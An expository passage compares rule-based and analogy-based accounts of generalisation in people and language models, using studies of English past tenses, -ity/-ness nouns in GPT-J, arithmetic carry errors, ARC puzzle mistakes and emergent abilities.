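A rule learner's answer is obvious in the string task but harder to determine in language. The invented verb "spling" could become "splinged", by the general rule for English past tenses, or "splung", by a narrower rule that covers "fling" and "cling". A useful comparison program has to learn its own rules from data and give a definite answer for every item.

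*Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (Albright and Hayes, 2002) describes a rule-learning program called the Minimal Generalization Learner. It reads pairs of present and past forms, written as sounds, and begins with a separate rule for each verb, such as "add a *t* sound to *miss*" and "add a *t* sound to *press*". It then compares rules that make the same change and keeps what their contexts share. "Miss" and "press" both end in an *s* sound after a similar kind of vowel, so the new rule adds *t* to any verb that ends that way. Further comparisons give broader rules, up to one that covers every regular verb, but the program also keeps the narrow rules.

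It then scores each rule. The scope is the number of known verbs the rule applies to, and the hits are those it gets right. Hits divided by scope gives the rule's reliability, but a rule that has been right 5 times out of 5 deserves less trust than one that has been right 990 times out of 1,000. The program therefore adjusts the figure and takes a cautious estimate:

adjusted reliability *a* = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

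confidence = *a* − *z* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/scope)

The setting *z* controls how heavily the program penalises small samples. With *z* = 1, the rule with 5 hits out of 5 has a confidence of 0.79, and the rule with 990 out of 1,000 has 0.99.

For each possible change to a new verb, the program finds the applicable rule with the highest confidence and uses that confidence to score the resulting form. "Splinged" and "splung", for example, each get a score that researchers can compare with people's ratings or a language model's probabilities.

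Albright and Hayes argue that a learner needs very broad rules as well as narrow ones. Some English speakers pronounce the name "Bach" with its German final sound, which English words do not have. They agree that the past tense of the invented verb "to out-Bach" ends in *t*, although no English verb they know ends in that sound. (An analogy learner might still manage, because the sound is somewhat like the *f* in "laughed".)

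### A program that weighs every known word

The usual opponent is the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s for judgements about categories and linguists later adapted to words. It learns no rules. It stores every known case and compares a new one with all of them, so that similarity shrinks as the distance *d* between two words grows:

similarity = e^(−*c* × *d*)

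The setting *c* controls how fast similarity fades. To choose between two endings, such as -ity and -ness, the program adds up the similarities:

support for -ness = total similarity to known -ness words / total similarity to all known words

Suppose *c* = 1 and a new adjective has one known -ness word at distance 1 and ten known -ity words at distance 4. The -ness word contributes 0.37, while the -ity words contribute 0.018 each, or 0.18 in all. Support for -ness is 0.37/0.55, about 67 per cent, so the one close word outweighs the ten distant ones. If *c* is very large, only the closest word matters and the program becomes a nearest-neighbour learner.

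The result also depends on whether the program counts types, where each word in the vocabulary counts once, or tokens, where a word counts each time it occurs in the text. In the example, if each of the ten -ity words occurred 100 times as often as the -ness word, counting tokens would raise their total from 0.18 to 18, and -ity would win easily. The rule learner can also train on either.

### Past tenses of invented verbs

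Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, tested both kinds of program against people's ratings of past tenses for invented verbs. They also considered the dual-mechanism account, which has a single rule for all regular forms.

The ratings of irregular forms such as "splung" depended on the sound of the verb, as expected. The ratings of regular forms did too, which a single rule for all regular verbs cannot explain. The Minimal Generalization Learner can explain it, because it has many rules for regular verbs and assigns them different levels of confidence. In English, for example, every verb that ends in an *f*, *s*, *sh* or voiceless *th* sound is regular, so the program's rule for those verbs has very high confidence.

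The analogy program did worse. It missed patterns that depend on an abstract property of the word's structure. It also favoured implausible past tenses because the exponential formula allows a single very similar verb to have a large influence. Albright and Hayes concluded that people extend these patterns by rule.

Their result also shows that an effect of a word's sound on regular forms need not come from analogy. A learner with one rule treats all regular verbs alike, but a learner with hundreds of narrow rules is sensitive to sound too. Only a detailed comparison can show whether a rule program or an analogy program predicts the pattern better.

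However, the comparison was between particular programs. Defenders of analogy have replied that other analogical models, including one by the linguist Royal Skousen, do account for inflection. Albright and Hayes had earlier tried Skousen's model and found no settings at which it fitted their data well. Hahn and Chater had warned in 1998 that rule-based and similarity-based accounts each come in so many forms that evidence against one version has little bearing on the others.

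### Selfishness and sensitivity in GPT-J

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used the same two programs to study GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. They chose GPT-J because its training text is public, so the rule program and the analogy program could learn from the words in that text.

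Hofmann and colleagues tested how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. In the model's training text, adjectives ending in -ish always take -ness ("selfishness") and those ending in -able mostly take -ity ("availability"), while those ending in -ive and -ous vary much more. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the training text. They then used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns for each adjective.

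The table shows how often each program chose the same noun as GPT-J.

| Ending | Invented example | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

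All four versions tied on -able and -ish because they always chose -ity for -able and -ness for -ish, so these 100 adjectives contain no conflict items. For -ive and -ous, the analogy program that counted tokens matched GPT-J best.

The programs differed on the invented adjective "pepulative". Both versions of the rule program applied a rule that adjectives in -tive take -ity. Of the nouns formed from known adjectives in -lative, 88 end in -ity and 27 in -ness, so the analogy program also chose -ity when it counted types. But one of the closest words is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". The analogy program therefore chose -ness when it counted tokens, and so did GPT-J.

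### How strong is the evidence for analogy?

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy rather than by rule. The table supports this only weakly for -ive, where the best analogy version beat the best rule version by 2.6 percentage points, or 1.3 adjectives out of 50, which was not statistically significant. For -ous, the lead was significant. It was 9 points when both programs counted tokens, but 4.6 points, or 2.3 adjectives, against the rule program's better version, which counted types. The 12 prompts make the averages steadier but repeat the same 50 adjectives, so they add less information than new adjectives would.

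How the programs count words also matters more than whether they use rules or analogy. When both programs counted types, the rule program matched GPT-J better than the analogy program did on both endings. The evidence therefore favours only the kind of analogy that gives frequent words extra weight.

The programs agreed on 54 per cent of the -ive and -ous adjectives, so GPT-J's answers on those cannot help to decide between rules and analogy. It is fairer to count only the adjectives on which the programs disagreed. If the two versions that counted tokens disagreed on 20 of the 50 -ous adjectives, for example, a lead of 4.5 adjectives would mean that GPT-J matched the analogy program on about 12 and the rule program on about 8. GPT-J would then favour analogy, but this would not show that it doesn't use rules. A much stronger test would generate several hundred invented adjectives and keep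 only those on which the programs disagree.

The best program still chose a different noun from GPT-J about 30 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since GPT-J's preference can change with the prompt. But both programs compare only the forms of words, while GPT-J has also learned about meanings and splits words into chunks that need not match their sounds. A better rule program, perhaps one that combined several rules instead of using only the one with the highest confidence, might close the gap. The comparison shows which of the two programs is closer to GPT-J, but not whether GPT-J works the same way.

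Researchers could test this comparison by running it on the rule program instead of GPT-J. They would train the rule program on part of the data, treat its answers as if they came from an unknown model, and see whether the comparison identifies it as a rule learner. If the analogy program sometimes matches those answers better, a small lead for analogy on GPT-J's answers is weak evidence that GPT-J uses analogy.

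### Do frequent words rule out rules?

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument also covers the regular endings. On some accounts of grammar, a speaker who knows the rule for "selfishness" doesn't need to store the word, so how often it occurs should make no difference. An analogy learner stores every word, and frequent words leave a stronger trace.

They first checked whether GPT-J had memorised individual words. Across 48,995 real adjectives, its choice was the noun more common in its training text 89.5 per cent of the time. Even for adjectives ending in -ive, where the ending is a poor guide to the noun, the figure was 84.2 per cent.

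Hofmann and colleagues next took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns, the one in -ity or the one in -ness, occurs in the training text. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the log probability of the noun that occurs there minus that of the other noun, and compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. If GPT-J used a rule and stored nothing, its confidence should have been the same for both groups, but it was higher for the frequent nouns with all ten adjective endings and every prompt. The relative increase was largest for endings such as -ive and -ous, where -ity and -ness compete, and smallest for the most regular endings. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule.

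This does refute the idea that GPT-J stores no regular words. But a model could store a word and also have a rule that produces it. Suppose the rule contributes 10 units of confidence for a regular ending and 4 for a variable one, and memory of a frequent noun adds 2 units in both cases. Memory then raises confidence by 20 per cent for the regular ending and 50 per cent for the variable one. A learner that has a rule could therefore produce the pattern that Hofmann and colleagues found.

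Resemblance also affected Brumby and Hahn's participants, who clearly knew the rule. An effect of frequency is even less surprising in a language model, because its training rewards it for giving common words a high probability.

Invented words are a cleaner test, and changing the training text would be better still. If GPT-J prefers "pepulativeness" because of analogy with "manipulativeness", a model trained without "manipulativeness" and closely related words should show a weaker preference. A small model would take little enough compute to retrain this way.

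### Types for people, tokens for models?

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers which nouns they preferred. The analogy program that counted types matched the majority preference most often, at 76 per cent for adjectives in -ive and 64 per cent for those in -ous, compared with 63.2 and 50.3 per cent for GPT-J and 44 and 40 per cent for GPT-4. They infer that people generalise over the words they know, however common each is, while language models depend on how often each word occurs, and that GPT-4 was, if anything, less like people than GPT-J.

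The majority was an unreliable standard, though. In the study's 2024 preprint, agreement among participants was 0.90 for -ish and 0.59 for -able, but only 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Eleven people judged each adjective, so replacing one or two of them could have reversed the majority for many -ive and -ous adjectives. With 50 adjectives per ending, the 95 per cent intervals for GPT-4's scores on these two endings are roughly 30 to 58 per cent and 26 to 54 per cent, and both include the 50 per cent expected by chance.

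The preprint also compares GPT-4's answers with those of the two programs. When both programs counted tokens, the analogy program matched GPT-4 on 50 per cent of the adjectives for -ive and 80 per cent for -ous, compared with 48 and 76 per cent for the rule program. These differences amount to one adjective for -ive and two for -ous, too few to support extending the conclusion about GPT-J to GPT-4.

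In another comparison of people and models, Hofmann and colleagues used 2,835 rare words with existing familiarity ratings instead of invented words. People found rare words with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", more familiar than the others because they recognised the parts. GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities than the others, which fits a model that depends on word counts. But familiarity and probability are different measures, because a person can find a word familiar without expecting to come across it.

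### Invented nouns that test less than they seem to

A correct answer for an invented word, such as Berko's "wug", can come from a rule or from analogy. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) compares how six language models and 160 people form the plurals of invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models were about as accurate as people, and did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, which have fewer speakers and less text online.

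Pantelidou and colleagues made the nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, which gave "bocket", "rospital" and "sottle". A learner would answer "sottles" whether it applied the rule or copied the plural of "bottle", and more training text should help in either case. The experiment therefore shows that the models can form plurals of new nouns, but not how. An invented noun like "zild" would be more informative, because the rule gives "zilds" while copying from "child" gives "zildren".

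Children learn that balls are round, and they also learn the more abstract rule that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small transformers, with up to 25.6 million parameters, learn this rule. Cacioli trained them on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the invented adjectives stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. For each of the 32 nouns, the shape was always the same but the colour and texture varied. The models then had to choose between two shapes for a noun. They were right every time for nouns from training and 50 to 52 per cent of the time for new nouns.

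Cacioli takes this as evidence that the models memorised the nouns without learning that names go with shapes. But the training data does not indicate which shape a new noun has, so a learner that knew all zulls share a shape would still have to guess which one, and would also score 50 per cent. Comparing the models with an ideal rule learner on the same two-choice questions would have shown that these underdetermined items could not separate the accounts.

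A follow-up test supplied the missing information by having the model read one sentence about a zull before predicting the shape of a zull. On average, the correct shape moved up from rank 5.65 to rank 4.28 in the model's predictions. But it moved up almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The model had become more likely to repeat a shape it had just read, whatever the noun, which is evidence that it did not apply the rule.

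This failure may still not be evidence that the model lacked the rule. Training had never adjusted the numbers that represent the new nouns, so the model processed all of them in nearly the same way. If it barely distinguished "zull" from the other new nouns, it could not identify which noun the example was about. Marcus's network had a similar problem with new syllables.

Another of Cacioli's conditions had two groups of nouns, one with a constant shape and one with a constant texture. For the texture group, the models scored 98 to 100 per cent when the question used the group's usual sentence pattern but only 14 to 24 per cent when it gave just the noun. They seem to have relied on the sentence pattern to choose the kind of word that came next. A simpler possibility is that they favoured shape words by default, which would also explain why they scored below chance when given just the noun.

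Rules and analogy can also predict what a learner will avoid. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and earlier experiments found that they extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same kind. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, report that larger language models can interpret a new word from the sentence pattern around it, but that even the largest do not avoid putting new adjectives of this kind before nouns. A learner that relied on a few close neighbours, such as "asleep" and "afraid", should have avoided doing so. The result fits a learner with a general rule that adjectives can precede nouns, but it also fits an analogy learner that gave weight to the thousands of ordinary adjectives.

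### Spanish verbs and the shape of the errors

Averages can hide how differently two learners behave, for example on Spanish verbs. The verb "poner" (to put) has the stem *pon-* in most of the present tense, as in "pones" (you put). But "pongo" (I put) has the stem *pong-*, as do all present subjunctive forms, such as "ponga". Several hundred verbs follow this pattern, which has no obvious basis in sound or meaning.

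Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five kinds of small transformer on Spanish verbs and tested them on 15 invented verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. In each question, the model received two forms of a verb and had to produce a third. The table shows how often the models' answers had the expected stem when 10 per cent of their training verbs followed the irregular pattern.

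| Learner | "I" form | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Three transformers that ignore the order of grammatical labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Two transformers that treat labels as an ordered sequence | 47–50% | 47–50% |

Every transformer scored higher on average than the people, but none behaved like them. The three that ignored the order of the labels had apparently learned a simpler pattern, that the subjunctive takes the special stem, and did not extend it to the "I" form. On real verbs, the same three had correctly grouped the "I" form with the subjunctive. The other two scored about as well as random guessing between two stems.

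Another problem is that the invented verbs' stems alternated in ways that do not occur in Spanish, such as between *bus-* and *but-*. The transformers had never seen these alternations, so they may have known which forms share a stem but failed because the alternations were unfamiliar. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish this from not knowing which forms share a stem. A test using new verbs with a familiar alternation, like the one in "poner", could distinguish the two explanations.

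### How many exceptions a rule can survive

The Tolerance Principle, which the linguist Charles Yang proposed in 2016, makes an unusually exact prediction about rule learners. In Yang's theory, a learner with a rule must check a list of exceptions before applying it. If the list is too long, remembering every case separately is faster. Yang derived the point at which the rule stops being worthwhile. With *N* different cases, a learner will adopt the rule only if the number of exceptions is at most

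*N* / ln *N*

For 16 cases, the limit is 16/2.77 = 5.77, so a learner should accept a rule with five exceptions but not six. As predicted, 14-month-old infants in an experiment learned a word-order rule from 11 sentences that followed it and 5 that did not, but not from 10 that followed it and 6 that did not. The theory also predicts that repeating the same sentences makes no difference, because the limit depends only on the number of types.

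Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested these predictions on BabyBERTa, a small transformer designed to learn from about as much text as a young child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of six invented words. In sentences that followed the rule, the last three words repeated the first three with the first two swapped (ABC BAC). In the exceptions, the last two were swapped instead (ABC ACB). They then used words absent from the training sentences to test whether the model gave ABC BAC a higher probability than ABC CAB, an order that never occurred in training.

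BabyBERTa could learn the rule, but it needed thousands of sentences, and repeating them helped a great deal. With 4,000 sentences, it learned nothing after four passes through the data but a good deal after ten. Ten passes through 4,000 sentences had about the same effect as four passes through 10,000, and in both cases the model saw 40,000 sentences, counting repeats.

The results also showed no sign of the predicted threshold, which for 4,000 sentences is 482 exceptions, or 12 per cent. Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions grew, and often remained high well beyond the threshold. Friedman and colleagues found no significant drop at the threshold in any of the six sets of results they examined. A second experiment, with the much simpler rule that a string of 16 digits begins with 1, gave similar results.

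These results show that BabyBERTa does not learn rules in the way Yang describes, but not that it relies on analogy, because other rule learners would not produce a threshold either. In the Minimal Generalization Learner, for example, a rule's confidence declines smoothly as its exceptions increase. BabyBERTa's success with new words is also hard to explain by resemblance between whole words, although it may have recognised fragments that the new words shared with old ones.

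Not all human learners behave as the principle predicts. According to Friedman and colleagues, children aged 5 to 7 in one artificial-language experiment showed an all-or-nothing pattern based on types, but adults seemed to follow token frequency. Another experiment found that both type and token frequency affected adults. A gradual decline or an effect of repetition is therefore a poor way to tell a language model from an adult human.

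## What almost-correct answers do and do not show

A model's wrong answers can be better evidence than its right ones of whether it follows a rule, because a question usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, and different methods lead to different mistakes. But being close to the correct answer is weaker evidence than people often assume, because in many tasks learners without the rule often come close too. If a model answers 105 when the correct answer is 115, we can conclude that it has nearly learned to add only if learners without the rule rarely come that close.

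### "Goed" and "breaked"

The best case for inferring a rule from an error comes from children's past tenses. About 180 English verbs are irregular, and children sometimes give them the regular ending, an error linguists call over-regularisation. Marcus (1996) points out in *Why do children say "breaked"?* that parents almost never make these errors, so children cannot just be imitating them. In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Steven Pinker and others analysed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from 83 children and wrote that the errors "seem paradigmatic of rule use".

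A child's "goed" is good evidence of rule learning because it is exactly the form that a particular rule produces and the child has probably never heard it. The argument does not depend on the error being close to the correct form, since "goed" has hardly anything in common with "went".

Like "wugs", "goed" shows only that the child has generalised, because it could also come from analogy with "showed" and "rowed". "Singed" for "sang" is better evidence of a rule, because a child who copied a similar verb would probably copy "ring" or "spring", which are irregular too. But a learner can make this kind of error without a built-in rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's network did, and *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) reports a more modern network whose only errors on irregular verbs were of this kind, such as "throwed". It never produced blends such as "ated".

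For language models, the argument usually fails earlier, because they may well have seen the wrong form in training. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) lists 92 irregular English verbs and finds the regularised form of every one, including "beginned" and "thinked", in GPT-2's training text.

The frequency of an error can also be consistent with more than one explanation. Children over-regularise a median of only about 2.5 per cent of irregular past-tense forms. Marcus, Pinker and their co-authors took this to mean that a child who knows "went" also knows that it is the correct form, and says "goed" only as a slip. Maratsos replied in *More overregularizations after all* that the overall rate would be low for most children even if they considered both forms acceptable.

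Comparing different kinds of error is more informative. According to *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), children over-regularise however common the regular pattern is, but they less often make the opposite error of treating a regular verb as irregular. The paper argues that neural networks still depend too much on frequency and do not reproduce this asymmetry.

### Three ways to be wrong by four

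For example, Hu and colleagues' addition test leaves out the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. The table shows how three simple learners would do on those sums.

| Learner | 50 + 50 | 57 + 58 | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer to the nearest remaining sum | 89 or 111 | 118 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Estimates the total, with random errors (standard deviation 5) | around 100 | around 115 | about 8% | about 4.0 |
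| Adds in columns but always drops the carry from the units | 100 | 105 | 59% | 4.1 |

The copier has only its stored sums to work from. Its error equals the number of steps to the nearest remaining sum, which is 1 for 40 + 40 and 11 for 50 + 50. The column adder carries out all but one step of the addition procedure. It is right on 261 sums and exactly 10 too low on the other 180. Yet on average their answers are equally close to the correct ones, within about 4 per cent.

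These learners differ in where they go wrong and in which direction. The copier gets worse towards the middle of the gap, whether or not a sum involves a carry. The column adder makes errors only when the units add up to at least 10, and makes them equally often at the edge and in the middle. It also makes them outside the gap. For example, it answers 45 to 27 + 28, a sum it saw in training and the copier would get right. The estimator's errors fall on both sides of the correct answer and don't depend on carries, though they might also grow towards the middle if its estimates get worse far from the training data.

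A single wrong answer may not show how a model made its mistake. If a model answers 90 to 49 + 51, it may have dropped the carry or copied the answer to 39 + 51. The answer 105 to 57 + 58 is more useful because dropping the carry gives 105, while copying would give 118. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2's direct answers became less accurate with distance, and their accuracy did not vary with the carries. This is evidence against dropped carries but not against poor estimation.

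### Where carry errors occur

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models and the open model Gemma 3 27B on adding two numbers and writing just the answer, using 100 pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. These models are no longer the newest, but the paper's analysis of their mistakes is unusually careful.

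Close carry and misalignment errors together made up 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a close carry error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini's were misalignments.

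Misalignment errors show that an answer's closeness to the correct sum is a poor measure of rule-following. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number by one place gets 5,679,006, more than eight times the correct answer. Someone who made that mistake on paper would clearly be adding in columns. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum. They allowed 20 possible shifts, and there are about a million possible six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would match only about 0.002 per cent of the time.

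The rate of close carry errors should also be compared with chance. About a fifth of columns are close calls, and in each of them only one of the nine possible wrong digits would count as a close carry error. If the first wrong digit were random, about 2 per cent of errors would be close carry errors.

Bie and colleagues also tested whether the slips were independent, with the same chance of an error at every close carry, like the alphabet look-ups in the letter-string calculation. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first error. The counts matched the prediction for independent slips closely for some models, above all Gemma 3 27B, and less well for others. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

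A learner that has the column rule and sometimes forgets a carry should make independent slips, and should forget the carry from 9 + 9 about as often as the one from 5 + 5. In long sums, only about a fifth of the columns that produce a carry add up to exactly 10, so only about a fifth of this learner's forgotten carries should be close ones. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors were far more common than other carry errors. They conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add and rely on error-prone strategies.

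Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose one such strategy. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. On their account, the model does not work out each carry as a whole number. It estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, from the column totals to the right:

potential = (next column's total)/10 + (the total after that)/100 + …

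In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. A small error in the model's estimate would not change that carry, but it could easily push a potential of 1.02 below 1 and make the carry 0. Wen and colleagues estimated the noise at about 0.05, which would produce a wrong carry about a third of the time at 1.02 and almost never at 1.51. The observed error rates rose sharply when the potential was near a whole number, and the fitted curve explained 80 per cent of their variation.

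This kind of estimate differs from analogy because it depends only on the digits that determine the carry. It also differs from applying the column rule with occasional memory errors. A third possibility is that the model, which writes the answer from left to right, doesn't take into account enough of the digits further right. It needs them when a column's digits add up to 9, because that column carries only if it receives a carry. If this is the only problem, the model should do well on columns whose digits add up to 10, such as 5 + 5, whereas a noisy estimate should produce errors there too.

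### How close is close by chance?

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tried to extend the carry-potential account to multiplication. They gave 16,991 problems to five small open models. Qwen3.5-2B answered 56.4 per cent correctly, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average.

A rough sense of a product's size is enough to produce errors this small, so they do not show that a model can almost multiply. Suppose a program gets the first two digits of a four-digit product right and fills in the other two at random. It would be off by 33 on average, which is 1.1 per cent of a product of 3,000.

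The carry-potential account fitted the two-digit multiplications worse than a flat line did. However, Bolton and colleagues noticed that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7 per cent of the time. Random errors would match 44.4 per cent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

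They also calculated a baseline from the digits the model tended to write. This made almost no difference for the tens column, but it raised the units baseline from 44.4 to 79.1 per cent, because three-quarters of the products are even and the model favoured even digits. The observed figure for the units column was 89.8 per cent. Against the simple baseline, that would have looked almost as remarkable as the tens result, but most of the apparent pattern comes from the model's preference for even digits.

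Patterns found by reading through errors need extra caution. Someone who checks 20 unrelated patterns at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one by luck. With 3,542 wrong tens digits, luck cannot explain the parity result, but the result may still not generalise. It was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 per cent, and at chance in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The Llama and Gemma models were also much less accurate, so either model family or accuracy could explain the difference. The safest approach is to define the category on half of the errors and count it in the other half, or in a new model.

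### Writing programs that make the same mistake

Researchers can list the likely mistakes in arithmetic in advance, but this is much harder for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few example pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and build the output for a new input, cell by cell. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) collected answers to 800 of these puzzles from 1,729 people, who had up to three attempts at each puzzle they saw.

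LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for rules that would produce the wrong answers. They started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly and used a language model to generate changes to a few lines that might produce someone's wrong answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it reproduced that answer.

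Before the search, the researchers removed every wrong answer within two cells of the correct one, unless the grid had fewer than ten cells. This removed 4.7 per cent of people's wrong answers. They considered these answers more likely to be misclicks than mistakes about the rule.

The search found a matching program for 49.1 per cent of the remaining wrong attempts. LeGris and colleagues then ran these programs on each puzzle's examples. In 20.9 per cent of the attempts with a matching program, the program got some but not all of the examples right. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a program that makes the rightmost shape red instead, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

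In another 1.7 per cent, the program got every example right and differed only on the test grid. These answers count as wrong, but the people who gave them may have inferred a rule that fits the examples. In the other 77.4 per cent, the program fitted none of the examples.

Someone who could see the examples is unlikely to have chosen a rule that fits none of them. Some of these people may have had a good rule and applied it badly, and others may have used a different method that happened to give the same grid. The search explained only about half of the attempts it covered, so only about 11 per cent of all those attempts fit a rule that works for at least one example. The study therefore gives good evidence that some errors come from partly correct rules, but much weaker evidence that most do.

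LeGris and colleagues searched for programs that produce people's wrong answers. On one half of the puzzles, these programs were 19.1 per cent shorter than the originals. Because the search itself favours shorter programs, they also ran it on correct answers, where the programs were 5.2 per cent shorter. The difference of 13.9 points is the evidence that people simplify.

They also planted 148 errors of known types. With up to three edits allowed, the search reproduced all but one of the grids, but found the exact program that generated them only about two-thirds of the time. The final label for the error type was right in 76.4 per cent of cases. Different programs often produce the same grid, so a program that reproduces an answer may not be the one that generated it. It would also help to know how often the search can reproduce wrong answers that nobody gave, such as correct grids with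 a few shapes changed at random.

### Do people and models make the same errors?

The researchers applied the same method to two open reasoning models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The table covers the 400 puzzles that people and models both attempted. The last two columns give shares of the errors for which the search found a program.

| Solver | Correct answers | Wrong answers within two cells | Program fits some examples | Program fits all examples |
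|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 4.4% | 22.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 7.3% | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 4.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 1.1% |

(People's accuracy is for first attempts, while their errors come from up to three.)

More accurate models made more near-miss errors and more errors that fit a partly correct rule, so closeness is at least a rough sign of overall ability. Some of the trend could arise because better solvers fail on different puzzles, but it also appeared on the 56 puzzles where people and every model setting made errors. On those puzzles, the share of programs that fit some of the examples rose from 20.2 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 40.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

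Removing the near-miss errors is harder to justify for the models, because they don't misclick. A model's near miss might come from copying a cell wrongly, but it might also come from a rule that is wrong in one small detail, and the filter discards both kinds of error.

People and models most often made the same type of error, basing the answer on the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency. But they tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model settings. Similar types of error are therefore weak evidence that people and models reason in the same way.

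### Partial credit and smooth progress

Many tests give partial credit for nearly right answers, which can change how learning seems to proceed. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *q*, independently. It gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁵, which is 3 per cent for *q* = 0.5, 59 per cent for *q* = 0.9 and 95 per cent for *q* = 0.99. As the share of correct digits rises steadily, the share of correct answers stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

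In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this point to question reports that language models suddenly acquire abilities as they grow. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) reproduces one of their examples, adding two four-digit numbers. Scores for exact answers jump, while the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn a wrong answer into the right one, falls gradually.

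Their argument shows that a sudden jump in exact answers need not reflect a sudden change in the model, but not that the model acquires the rule gradually. A program that gets the first two digits of a four-digit answer right and guesses the other two at random will get 55 per cent of its digits correct, but only 1 per cent of its answers. If it got better at estimating the size of the answer, its partial credit would rise even though it was no closer to having a method of adding.

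Partial credit also depends on how error is measured. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of answering 2724 when the correct answer is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Conversely, 299 is only 1 away from 300 but has no digit in the right place.

A real error can look small under one of the two measures and large under the other. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports 3,329 mistakes that the small model Gemma 2 2B made on sums below 1,000. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of them, the tens digit in 66 per cent and the units digit in 16 per cent. So in about a third of the mistakes, the model got the tens digit right and the hundreds digit wrong. Those answers were off by at least 91, although most had two of their three digits right.

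The choice of score does not explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random starting points, and scores each answer by the model's loss on the token it predicted worst. This score has no threshold, but the models still fell into two separate clusters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, likewise concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it remains unclear which reflect a change in how the model works.

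### When the wrong answers split the vote

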